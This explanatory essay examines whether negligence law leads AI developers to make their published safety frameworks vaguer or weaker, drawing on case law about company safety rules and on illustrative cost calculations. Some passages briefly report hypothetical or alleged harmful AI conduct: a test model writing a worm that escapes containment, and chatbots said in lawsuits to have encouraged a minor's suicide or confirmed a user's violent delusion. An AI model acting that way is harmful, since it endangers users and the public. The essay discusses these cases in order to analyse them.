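# Legal liability as an explanation for vague or weakened AI safety commitments

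## Safety frameworks, negligence and the claim that liability weakens them

The liability explanation is the hypothesis that negligence law is one reason AI developers weaken their published safety commitments or make them vague. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have issued policies that state which precautions they would take if a model had certain dangerous abilities. Some later versions promise less than earlier ones or leave more to the company's judgement. If a company writes down a precise precaution and then omits it, anyone harmed by its product can use the written commitment as evidence, so the company has a reason to write something looser. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. Competition between developers or the immature science of testing AI models could have produced the same wording.

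### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

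In most frameworks, a company commits to take certain actions if a model has certain capabilities. These commitments have four parts: a threat, a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards), the safeguards, and what the company will do if they are not ready. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons has all four. The threat is that a model helps somebody make such a weapon. The threshold, which OpenAI labels "High", is the point at which the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) in creating threats that experts already know about. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools that a novice had in 2021. Above the threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, along with security controls during development.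 If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI does not deploy the model.

A further threshold, "Critical", calls for safeguards while a model is still in development, whatever the plans for its release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

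All twelve frameworks in METR's survey include safeguards on deployment and eleven include security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Meta's framework does both, and commits Meta to stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger. A promise to stop training or deployment until the required safeguards are in place is a pause commitment. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) contained one, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. A framework may also contain a competitor clause, which ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do.

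How tightly a safety framework binds a company depends on its wording. A hard commitment is specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the developer broke it. Discretionary wording lets the developer judge whether, when or how to act. One sentence can contain both. For example, anyone can see whether OpenAI has released a model, but OpenAI decides whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. xAI's framework gives the company more discretion, since it outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

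Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer covered by the law can revise its framework but cannot simply withdraw it.

### How negligence works

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. Negligence, its most general form, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove four elements.

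- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care, as a company generally does to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or company in the circumstances.
- Causation: the breach led to the plaintiff's harm, by a route that the law recognises.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates, typically injury to a person or to property.

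Courts use industry custom, the precautions that firms in the same business usually take, to help decide what reasonable care required. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-related customs and standards as strong evidence of negligence.

In one of their hypothetical cases, a company testing a new model asks it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines. Their version doesn't mention a safety framework, but suppose the company's framework had promised to run such tests only on machines with no internet connection, and the staff skipped that step. The broken promise would bear on breach, because it suggests what the company thought careful testing required. The part of the framework that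 lists cyberattacks as a threat would bear on foreseeability, since harm that nobody could have foreseen usually brings no liability. The plaintiffs would still have to trace their losses to this worm and this company, and the framework would give them little help with that.

A company that weakens its commitments to reduce its liability does not remove the evidence that misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that developers' own acknowledgement of serious misuse tends to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable. A company could replace every "will" in its framework with "may" and still have publicly acknowledged that its models might help someone attack a power grid. To remove that evidence, it would have to cut the description of the threat, which explains why the framework exists.

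The law is less settled than the list of elements suggests. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the developers of general-purpose models, and American tort law differs from state to state. Some courts might apply strict liability, under which a defendant pays for certain harms even if it took all due care. A broken safety promise would then matter less, because the plaintiff would not need to prove carelessness.

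### The claim as a chain

Set out in full, the liability explanation has four links.

1. Plaintiffs can use a safety framework against the developer that published it.
2. That use raises the developer's tort exposure, which is the damages and legal costs it can expect from civil suits.
3. The people who draft the framework foresee this.
4. They weaken the text in response.

Each step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. A framework may be of little use to plaintiffs if a judge gives little weight to a company's own rules, or if the case ends before anyone examines the company's conduct. Some courts, for instance, might refuse to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal did with its model.

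A framework that reaches the jury does not necessarily raise a developer's expected losses. A developer that kept its promises can cite the framework in its own defence, and careful conduct lowers exposure in any event. Safety frameworks also deal with catastrophes, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident would do ten times as much damage as the developer is worth, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount, which limits how much stronger evidence can add to its expected losses. Legal exposure may therefore affect promises about moderate accidents, such as a worm that escapes from a test, more than promises about the disasters that prompted the frameworks. Any effect would also be difficult to observe from outside, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment. A damaging document would tend to raise the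 settlement amount rather than appear in a published ruling.

The claim that drafters foresaw liability needs evidence about the drafters themselves, who may be safety researchers who have never considered litigation or lawyers who think mostly about it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure does not mention lawyers, though they could advise at any of these stages.

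Finally, drafters who do foresee the exposure might leave the text alone while the company takes more care to live up to it. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect roughly this of tort law in general, arguing that the prospect of judgments and costly settlements pushes companies towards safer practices. This is the opposite of the effect that the liability explanation describes, but the two are compatible. A company could improve its testing and weaken its promises at the same time, for the same legal reason. Which response it favours probably depends on relative cost. Editing a sentence costs less than building a containment system, but it removes only one piece of evidence, while better containment makes the accident itself less likely.

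The explanation requires every link to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any single link. If, for illustration, each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain would have about a 41% chance. The true figures could be well above or below these, and they surely differ between companies and between clauses of the same framework.

### Text, promise and practice

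Discussions of weakened safety commitments often conflate three changes. The text may become vaguer, so that outsiders can no longer tell whether the developer has kept its word. The developer may promise less, even if it does so clearly. Or its practices may weaken, with less testing, poorer security and fewer releases delayed to fix problems.

A company can weaken a commitment without making it vague. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, but the standard's scope was clear both before and after the change. Wording can also change without any intended change in the commitment. Version 3.1 of the RSP, from April 2026, states that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, which the company says was already true under version 3.0.

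A company can fall short of its safety policy without changing the text. Anthropic's changelog (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under the RSP. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and revised the policy, including by lengthening the interval to six months. A plaintiff's lawyer might say that the company broke its own rule and then relaxed it, while an engineer might say that it replaced a poor rule with a better one. Readers cannot tell from the revised text alone which description is right.

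A company can also be more cautious in practice than its written framework requires. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out voluntary steps that Anthropic, the company Amodei heads, was taking. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that these include a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on its successors, and a delay of at least six weeks in training the next one. Version 3.4 of the RSP, from July, contains no such waiting period, so anyone who judged the company's caution by its framework alone would have missed both steps.

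The distinction between a developer's text and its practice matters legally because negligence concerns conduct. A developer that tests less worsens its legal position even if it keeps its text, whereas loosening the text and testing as carefully as before removes one piece of evidence from a future trial. The liability explanation therefore predicts changes in text and promises but makes no direct prediction about practice. Weaker wording may still affect practice indirectly. Anthropic credits past versions of its policy with acting as a "forcing function", meaning that a public requirement got work done that commercial priorities would otherwise have crowded out. If so, a company that softens its wording for legal reasons could also lose some of the pressure on its engineers.

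### Framework versions since 2023

The table lists the versions from five developers. Anthropic's dates come from the changelog in its current policy, and the date of OpenAI's first version comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The entries marked "current in December 2025" come from METR's survey, which lists the version in force at that time but doesn't give its release date.

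| Developer | Framework and version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | September 19, 2023 |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 |
| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version | December 2023 |
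| | Version 2 | current in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | current in December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | current in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | current in December 2025 |

Anthropic's record of safety framework revisions is by far the most detailed, partly because the company revises often and partly because it publishes a changelog. Any history of these revisions will therefore rely heavily on Anthropic, and patterns in its drafting may not hold across the industry.

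OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic was considering a further update to the RSP in November, this time to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch's account of a filing Anthropic made before a planned share sale.

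## How courts use a company's own safety rules

American courts have dealt with broken company safety rules for more than a century, in suits against defendants such as railways, streetcar companies, shops and hospitals. Those rules were usually internal manuals rather than published policies, but the suits are the best guide to what would happen if an AI developer broke its safety framework and somebody got hurt. In most states a jury could probably hear about the violation and would weigh it with the other evidence, because a company's own rules do not set the standard of care.

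### From a published framework to the courtroom

A plaintiff must first obtain the documents through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant material from the other. Companies often resist handing over their manuals, and a guide for financial institutions on JD Supra, written from the defendant's side, collects cases in which judges sided with the company. In one, a federal court in New York refused to make an investment bank disclose its policy on separating analysts from bankers, because the policy could not show whether anyone had followed it.

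A developer that has published its framework can no longer keep the text from plaintiffs, so the dispute would move to the records behind it, such as test results, the memo that judged the safeguards adequate, and messages about a skipped step. Plaintiffs could argue that each of these bears on whether the developer kept its commitments. The same guide offers some support for this argument, since it also describes a case in which a federal court in Illinois ordered a bank to produce its investment committee's minutes because they might show what the bank knew.

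The jury sees a document obtained in discovery only if the judge finds it admissible. Courts usually admit a company's own rules, on reasoning that goes back at least to *Sarah E. Stevens, administratrix, v. Boston Elevated Railway Company* (1904). A streetcar had hit a carriage after the motorman failed to sound his gong, which the company's Rule 83 required whenever he passed a vehicle. The company argued that the rule should not be admitted as evidence. Massachusetts's highest court disagreed because the methods a proprietor adopts to protect others are "some evidence of what he thinks necessary or proper" to keep them safe. The court knew of one contrary decision, from Minnesota.

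The same opinion distinguishes precautions a company takes before an accident from those it adds afterwards. Courts generally refuse to treat a later precaution as proof of earlier negligence, because a careful company may learn from an accident it could not have expected. A developer could therefore tighten its framework after an incident without conceding that the old version was careless. The version in force on the day of the accident would matter most.

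Plaintiffs can also use a company's safety rules to show that it knew of a danger, as well as to prove the standard of care. *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action* (Winters, 1959) found that courts usually admitted rules as evidence of such knowledge. In an Arizona case, a railway's rule required a crew member to go into any unguarded crossing before loose cars rolled across it. The court admitted the rule because it indicated that the railway realised, or should have realised, the risk. A plaintiff who uses a rule this way does not need to show that anyone broke it.

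A company's rule can also help to show that a precaution was feasible, but according to Winters, it must specify a particular course of conduct rather than a degree of care. A promise to test hacking ability only on machines with no internet connection would qualify, while a promise to take appropriate care during testing would not. A developer that replaces the specific promise with the general one deprives future plaintiffs of evidence that the precaution was practicable, but leaves them the evidence that it knew of the danger. Dropping a precaution altogether has a similar effect, since Winters treats a company's rule as some evidence of feasibility only until the company abandons it. A plaintiff could still ask why the developer had thought the precaution workable a year earlier.

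### Three answers on what a broken rule proves

Courts have given three different answers on what a broken company rule proves about the standard of care.

- It is no evidence, at least where the rule demands more than reasonable care.
- It is some evidence, which jurors weigh with everything else they have heard.
- It is close to decisive, in that a plaintiff can win with little other proof of what care required.

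Texas is often placed in the first group because of the Texas Supreme Court's December 2004 decision in *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham*. Larry Fulgham was hauling FFE's trailer when the assembly that joined it to his tractor broke loose, and both vehicles overturned. The Fulghams blamed rusty or loose bolts and said that FFE had not inspected the trailer properly. Federal rules required an annual inspection, while FFE's own policy called for one every sixty days, with a visual check for loose bolts and heavy rust.

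The Fulghams' safety expert knew of no industry standard for inspecting such trailers. He considered a sixty-day interval reasonable because FFE had chosen it. The trial judge excluded this opinion and ended the case in FFE's favour before it reached the jury. The Texas Supreme Court agreed that the Fulghams needed an expert, since few people outside trucking know how much rust makes a coupling dangerous. It also held that FFE's policy, "taken alone", did not establish what a reasonably prudent operator would do, and the Fulghams had offered no admissible evidence of that standard.

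According to the guide on JD Supra, *Fulgham* means that a company's policies are no evidence of the standard of care in Texas. The opinion is narrower, because the phrase "taken alone" leaves room for an expert who has independent grounds for a standard to cite the company's policy in support. The court also did not decide whether the trial judge was right to exclude the expert's opinion, and sent that question back to the lower court. New York law comes closer to the rule the guide describes. The state's highest court held in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence where the rule goes beyond reasonable care.

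New York's test would be awkward to apply to AI. To decide whether a developer's framework goes beyond reasonable care, a judge needs some idea of what reasonable care requires, and for a technology this new, the frameworks are among the few sources on that question. In Texas, the plaintiff would have to rely on an expert, because testing a frontier model is further from a juror's experience than inspecting a trailer. An expert who said that a developer should have run a test because it had promised to would repeat the Fulghams' mistake. Testimony that most leading developers run the same test would be stronger, because it is evidence of industry custom.

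A single company's promise would count for even less if courts held AI developers to a professional standard, as they do doctors. A developer would then be liable only for departing from an established custom. If it promised more than its rivals but did only what they did, it would break its promise and still meet the standard. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) suggests that a professional standard may suit the field because its practices are still changing quickly.

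### Wal-Mart's manual and the jury

Indiana courts give the second answer, and the Indiana Supreme Court's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002) shows the limits of that answer. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart and sued the company. Both sides agreed to put parts of the store's manual before the jury, including procedures that required employees to cordon off a spill, clean it up at once and never leave it unattended. Former and current staff disagreed about whether these procedures applied outdoors.

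The judge gave the jury an instruction that Wright had proposed. Its first paragraph said that jurors could consider violations of the manual along with the other evidence. The second said that a violation tended to show the degree of care "recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000 and reduced them to $420,000 because it found her 30% at fault.

The Indiana Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because it found two mistakes in the second paragraph. The first was assuming that Wal-Mart's rules reflected its view of ordinary care. A company may ask more of its staff than the law does, or may want dry floors for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a tidy appearance or undamaged stock. The second was treating Wal-Mart's view as relevant at all. Negligence law uses an objective standard, so a company that sincerely believes it is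 being careful has no defence if its conduct falls short. By the same logic, a company that believes it should do more than reasonable care requires is not legally bound to do so.

An AI developer could use only part of this reasoning. It could hardly claim that a policy on catastrophic risk has nothing to do with safety, but it could argue that the policy goes beyond ordinary care. Some developers describe their frameworks as voluntary or experimental, which would help them make that argument. The plaintiff could still show the jury the framework, since Wal-Mart did not dispute that its manual was admissible and the court did not object to the first paragraph of the jury instruction.

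The formal limit may also matter less to jurors than to lawyers. Wright's lawyers brought up work rules while questioning potential jurors, one of whom agreed that breaking her own employer's rules would mean falling below what the company thought reasonable. They returned to the manual in their opening statement and read it aloud in closing. The court relied on this history when it refused to call the faulty instruction harmless. On a retrial, the lawyers could have read the same pages aloud, and the judge would have followed with a more careful instruction. It is hard to know how many jurors would remember the distinction.

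### States that give company rules more weight

Massachusetts also treats a broken safety rule as some evidence of negligence, though not conclusive evidence, and its courts have applied this principle more generously to plaintiffs. Under the state's *Guide to Evidence Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025), either party can offer safety rules as evidence of appropriate care, so they can also help a careful defendant.

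The case closest to the third answer is *Esther Polonsky vs. Union Hospital* (1981), decided by the Massachusetts Appeals Court. A nurse gave Polonsky, who was 80 and recovering from a heart attack, a sleeping drug. She woke confused at about midnight, climbed out of bed where the lower side rails were down, fell and broke her hip. Under a hospital regulation, confused patients were supposed to have their side rails up, and the drug's manufacturer warned of dizziness and falls in elderly people. Polonsky called no expert to testify that the nurse had been careless. The court still upheld her $20,000 award, reasoning that the regulation was "in a sense, an expert opinion" on when to raise the rails.

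The jury could thus use the hospital's rule to decide what care required, while FFE's inspection policy could not serve that purpose in Texas. But *Polonsky* permitted a finding of negligence without requiring one. The drug warning also helped the plaintiff, and laypeople can judge bed rails more easily than trailer couplings. A court might be more reluctant to let a safety framework replace expert testimony on the containment of AI models.

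California's wording also favours plaintiffs. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the wife and son of a man who died in a collision with a police car sued the city. The Supreme Court of California said that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence "that due care requires the course of conduct prescribed in the rule". This is hard to reconcile with *Wright*, where the Indiana court refused to let jurors treat the company's rules as its own view of ordinary care. Many current suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, so *Dillenbeck* may matter more to AI developers than the better-known Indiana and Texas cases.

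Massachusetts law limits the use of a company's own safety rules as evidence in two ways, both set out in *Lev v. Beverly Enterprises* (2010). A chef at a nursing home had drinks with his supervisor at a restaurant, drove off and hit a pedestrian. The pedestrian argued that the supervisor should have enforced the employer's alcohol policy. The court held that a company's policy cannot create a duty of care where none already exists. It added that this policy was meant to protect residents, staff and visitors, so a member of the public could not rely on it.

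### The worry about punishing high standards

Judges who limit the weight of company rules often say they do so to avoid discouraging companies from adopting them. In *Titchnell v. United States* (1982), a federal appeals court warned that treating a hospital's own guidelines as the legal standard would "unfairly penalize health care providers who strive for excellence". A hospital that held itself to no higher standard than its neighbours would be better off. The Texas Supreme Court quoted the *Titchnell* passage at length in *Fulgham*. The Indiana Supreme Court called its own legal rule "salutary" because it lets companies follow best practices without turning them into legal requirements.

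Other courts have gone further and predicted how companies would respond. In *Briggs v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority*, quoted in the guide on JD Supra, a federal appeals court said some companies might rewrite their procedures "in such a manner as to impose minimal duties". In *Longacre v. Yonkers* (1923), New York's highest court worried that the more carefully an employer regulated its employees, the more liability it would face.

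These judges described the mechanism behind the liability explanation long before AI developers had safety frameworks. Because the warning is in the case law, it is more plausible that lawyers would advise a developer to write cautiously. But the judges were reasoning about incentives, and neither the Texas nor the Indiana opinion cites a company that had weakened its rules. A court that acts on this concern also reduces the incentive, so developers should have the least to fear in states such as New York and more to fear in Massachusetts and California.

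### Promises that create a duty

In the cases discussed so far, the defendant already owed the plaintiff reasonable care, and the broken rule served as evidence of breach. Choi notes that defendants rarely contest duty, because modern courts define it broadly. A claim can still fail for lack of duty when a third party did the damage, or when the plaintiff lost money without suffering injury or property damage. There are two arguments that a developer's public promises could also help a plaintiff establish duty.

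The older argument is settled law in its general form. Someone who has no duty to protect others but takes on the task must do it with reasonable care. Lawyers call this liability for an undertaking. Under the version in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, a third party who suffers physical harm must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the third party, or that the harm resulted from someone's reliance on the undertaking.

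A company's manual can help prove what the company undertook to do. In *Seay v. Travelers* (1987), a Texas case described in the JD Supra guide, an insurer had inspected a customer's boiler, and its manual told inspectors to report any code violations they found. The plaintiff offered the manual as evidence of why the insurer did inspections, but did not claim that the manual itself created the duty. This argument avoids the rule in *Lev* because the duty comes from doing the work, and the manual helps show the work's purpose.

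Suppose a developer promises to monitor its model for attempted cyberattacks, and a hospital scales back its own monitoring because of that promise. If the developer monitors carelessly and an attacker shuts down the hospital's equipment, an injured patient could argue that the developer is liable because the hospital relied on its promise. Most victims would have a weaker case, since they will never have heard of the developer's safety framework. A developer that published the promise but never set up any monitoring might even argue that it had undertaken nothing. How courts would apply these rules to a safety framework is an open question.

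*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Yale Law School professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that courts recognise a new duty for developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The argument starts from cases where existing law gives the victim no remedy. For example, if a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has lost only money, and negligence law seldom imposes a duty to prevent purely financial loss.

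One of his grounds for the new duty is that many developers have voluntarily committed to governments, including the American government, to guard against such models. He finds it plausible that courts should now estop these developers from denying this responsibility. Estoppel generally stops a party from going back on a position when that would be unfair to others. He presents the argument as a reason for judges to extend the law.

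If courts accepted the proposal, rewriting a framework would protect a developer less than the liability explanation assumes. The developer's commitment to governments would still help show that it had a duty, even if it had since changed the framework's terms for fulfilling that duty. Ramakrishnan also proposes that a plaintiff be allowed to reach the jury by showing that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence that the developer was careless. The plaintiff would then have less need to show that the developer broke its own commitments.

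### The suits against AI developers

Courts have begun to hear tort claims over general-purpose models, but the cases Ramakrishnan lists are mostly about chatbots and their users. The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, resemble his hypothetical in which a chatbot encourages a minor to commit suicide. Seven more complaints against OpenAI followed in California courts on November 6. In December, First County Bank sued over facts like those in another of his examples, in which a chatbot confirms a user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him and the user kills her.

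The most advanced case on the list is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the company behind the Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it in 2025. Character.AI and Google then agreed to settle it and four related suits, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg Law report that Ramakrishnan cites. The settlement fits the expectation that most viable claims will end before a court decides what the company's documents prove.

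The list gives complaints and filing dates for the OpenAI suits, but no judgments. It includes no ruling on the use of a safety framework as evidence, and it does not show whether any complaint quotes one. It also includes no suit over an AI agent that entered another organisation's computer systems. Any claim about how the company-rule cases apply to safety frameworks is therefore still a prediction from older law.

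The chatbot suits would be a poor test of whether safety frameworks create liability, because the frameworks rarely cover the effect of a conversation on a distressed user. Massachusetts courts admit a company's rule as evidence only if the harm is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. Under that approach, a developer's broken promise to test its models for weapons risks would not help the family of someone who died by suicide. The family would have a stronger case using any rules the company had on how its chatbot should answer a suicidal person.

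A suit over an AI agent that broke into another company's systems would fit much better. Safety frameworks include cyberattacks among the threats they describe and, unlike the alcohol policy in *Lev*, aim to protect the public at large. The limits on duty might still apply if the victim lost business but suffered no property damage.

The plaintiff would also have to prove that breaking the rule caused the injury. In a case about a passenger on a Boston-area bus, the Massachusetts Appeals Court (1982) left the jury to decide both whether the transit authority had violated its rules and whether the violation had caused her injuries. Causation could be much harder to prove in a lawsuit against an AI developer. If a developer ran a promised evaluation two weeks late and someone misused the model in the meantime, the plaintiff would have to show that an on-time evaluation would have revealed the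 dangerous ability and that the developer would then have blocked the misuse. If the developer had instead broken a promise to keep the model off the internet during a test, the link to the damage would be far more direct. A drafter thinking about lawsuits would therefore have more reason to soften the promise about internet access than the one about the evaluation date.

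## When legal exposure rewards weaker wording

The judges who worried that companies would weaken their own rules were thinking of hospitals and transit systems. The closest argument about AI comes from Ramakrishnan, who thinks that tort law discourages developers from investigating their models' risks and disclosing what they find. His argument is about evidence of danger, and the idea that developers would also write vaguer safety frameworks is an inference from it. It is hard to find anyone who has made that claim directly about AI, although somebody may have.

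### From unwelcome evidence to unwelcome promises

Companies that make dangerous products already have commercial reasons not to look too hard for problems, since a bad test result can damage their reputation and attract scrutiny. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits strengthens those reasons. A company that tests thoroughly can cite its test records in court as evidence of diligence, but the same records may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant.

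He expects some of these incentives to be stronger in AI than in other dangerous industries. Regulators can make a chemical company test its products, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development. The public also relies on AI developers to work out what their models can do, because those companies have most of the expertise.

In one of his examples, a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on servers it controls. The servers can log how people use the model. If a criminal used it in a cyberattack, those logs could help the victims prove which model was involved. Once the weights are public, the victims may never be able to prove it. The requirement to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier kind of release, though negligence law discourages it, since a jury might find that choice careless.

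A safety framework, like a test result, is something a developer creates and a plaintiff can use against it. But a developer that skips a test does not learn whether its model is dangerous, which it may want to know for its own reasons. If it writes "appropriate safeguards" instead of listing them, it can still install every safeguard it would have listed, but it loses the chance to show a jury that it made a specific promise and kept it. Whether vague wording benefits the developer depends on how valuable that chance is.

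### The drafter's calculation

Suppose a developer has to choose between a hard commitment and vague wording for the same precaution. Its expected losses from lawsuits depend on four quantities:

- h, the chance that its model causes a harm for which victims could claim compensation;
- D, the damages it would pay if it lost;
- d, the chance that it departs from its own commitment;
- q, the chance that a court finds it negligent, which varies with what it promised and whether it complied.

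The two options then cost:

Hard commitment = h × D × [(1 − d) × q(complied) + d × q(departed)]

Vague wording = h × D × q(vague)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 1%, D is $2 billion, and the developer departs from its commitment 25% of the time. Under a hard commitment, a court finds the developer negligent 20% of the time if it complied and 70% if it departed, compared with 30% under vague wording. The developer's average chance of losing under the hard commitment is therefore 32.5%, and its expected cost is $6.5 million. Vague wording lowers the expected cost to $6.0 million, a saving of $500,000.

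In this example, keeping a hard commitment lowers the chance of losing by ten percentage points compared with vague wording, while breaking it raises the chance by forty. The developer would have to comply four times for every departure to break even, which means a d of 20%. If compliance earned no credit, so that q(complied) were also 30%, a hard commitment would carry a higher overall chance of losing than vague wording unless the developer never departed from it, in which case the two would be equal.

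A fairly disciplined company could still have a d above 20%, because d is the share of accidents in which the company had broken its rule, and accidents are more likely when somebody has skipped a precaution. If a developer broke its rule on 10% of occasions and each violation tripled the risk of an accident, a quarter of its accidents would follow a violation. Developers may also find it hard to predict whether they can keep a promise about tests that nobody has run before. Anthropic missed details of its own policy in the first year.

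The example so far assumes that the wording does not affect how carefully the developer behaves. This is a large assumption, since a hard commitment is meant to change behaviour. If the commitment cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.8%, its expected cost would fall to $5.2 million, $800,000 less than that of vague wording. Even an 8% reduction, from 1% to 0.92%, would make the commitment cheaper. Exposure to lawsuits therefore favours vague wording mainly for promises that the developer expects to break and that do little to prevent accidents.

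A company that promises to keep a test offline has a legal reason to soften the promise, because a plaintiff could easily connect a breach to the damage. But keeping the promise is also likely to prevent the accident. A drafter who thought only about how the wording would look in court might therefore weaken the promise that does most to prevent a lawsuit.

The saving of $500,000 is also tiny for a company that trains frontier models. With a 5% chance of harm and damages of $20 billion, the saving would grow to $25 million, which a lawyer would be more likely to notice but which is still less than a delayed product launch might cost. But the calculation leaves out some consequences of a broken promise. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the payout does, and a broken promise is easy for the public to understand. A jury might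 also see a deliberate departure as reckless and award punitive damages. If these raised the total to $3 billion whenever the developer had departed, the hard commitment would cost $8.25 million and the break-even d would fall to about 12%.

### How each evidence rule changes the answer

The table applies the same calculation to the courts' three answers on what a broken company rule proves, keeping h at 1%, D at $2 billion and d at 25%. It splits the third answer in two, because a court might give the commitment great weight only when it hurts the developer or also when it helps. The last row adds a rule under which a court could find the vagueness itself unreasonable. All the percentages are illustrative.

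| Treatment of the commitment | q if complied | q if departed | q if vague | Cost of hard commitment | Cost of vague wording | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence for either side | 30% | 30% | 30% | $6.0m | $6.0m | None: costs always equal |
| Some evidence | 20% | 70% | 30% | $6.5m | $6.0m | 20% |
| Close to decisive when broken | 20% | 90% | 30% | $7.5m | $6.0m | 14% |
| Close to decisive for both sides | 10% | 90% | 30% | $6.0m | $6.0m | 25% |
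| Some evidence, but vagueness may be unreasonable | 20% | 70% | 40% | $6.5m | $8.0m | 40% |

If neither side can use the commitment as evidence, the jury looks only at what the developer did, and the incentive to write vaguely disappears. This is roughly what the judges in *Titchnell* hoped to achieve. But the rule also removes the reward for keeping promises. Under the "some evidence" rule, a developer with a d of 5% would pay $4.5 million with a hard commitment, $1.5 million less than with vague wording. If the commitment couldn't be used as evidence, the developer would save nothing by making it. New York's version covers only a defendant's own rules that go beyond reasonable care, so a developer there would still run some risk by making ordinary promises.

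The "some evidence" rule, which Indiana applied in *Wright*, leaves developers that often depart from their commitments with a moderate incentive to weaken the wording. Giving a broken commitment more weight strengthens that incentive, but only if a kept commitment does not also gain weight. In the fourth row, the extra penalty for departing and the extra credit for complying cancel out at a d of 25%, and any developer more reliable than that would prefer the hard commitment. Massachusetts lets either side offer safety rules as evidence, so its plaintiff-friendly law need not push developers towards vagueness. The effect depends largely on whether a kept promise impresses jurors as much as a broken one angers them. I expect the anger to be stronger, but that is a guess.

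Ramakrishnan discusses an older proposal by the tort scholar William Powers that resembles the third row. Under one version, a manufacturer that departed from its own specifications would be presumed negligent unless it could show that it took reasonable care. The rule makes sense for a factory, which needs exact specifications to build its product and so cannot make them vague to limit its liability. But a developer can train a model under a vague safety framework, so the same rule would give AI developers more reason to avoid precision. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could simply transfer the rule to AI for a different reason: a dangerous flaw in a model is probably not a manufacturing defect.

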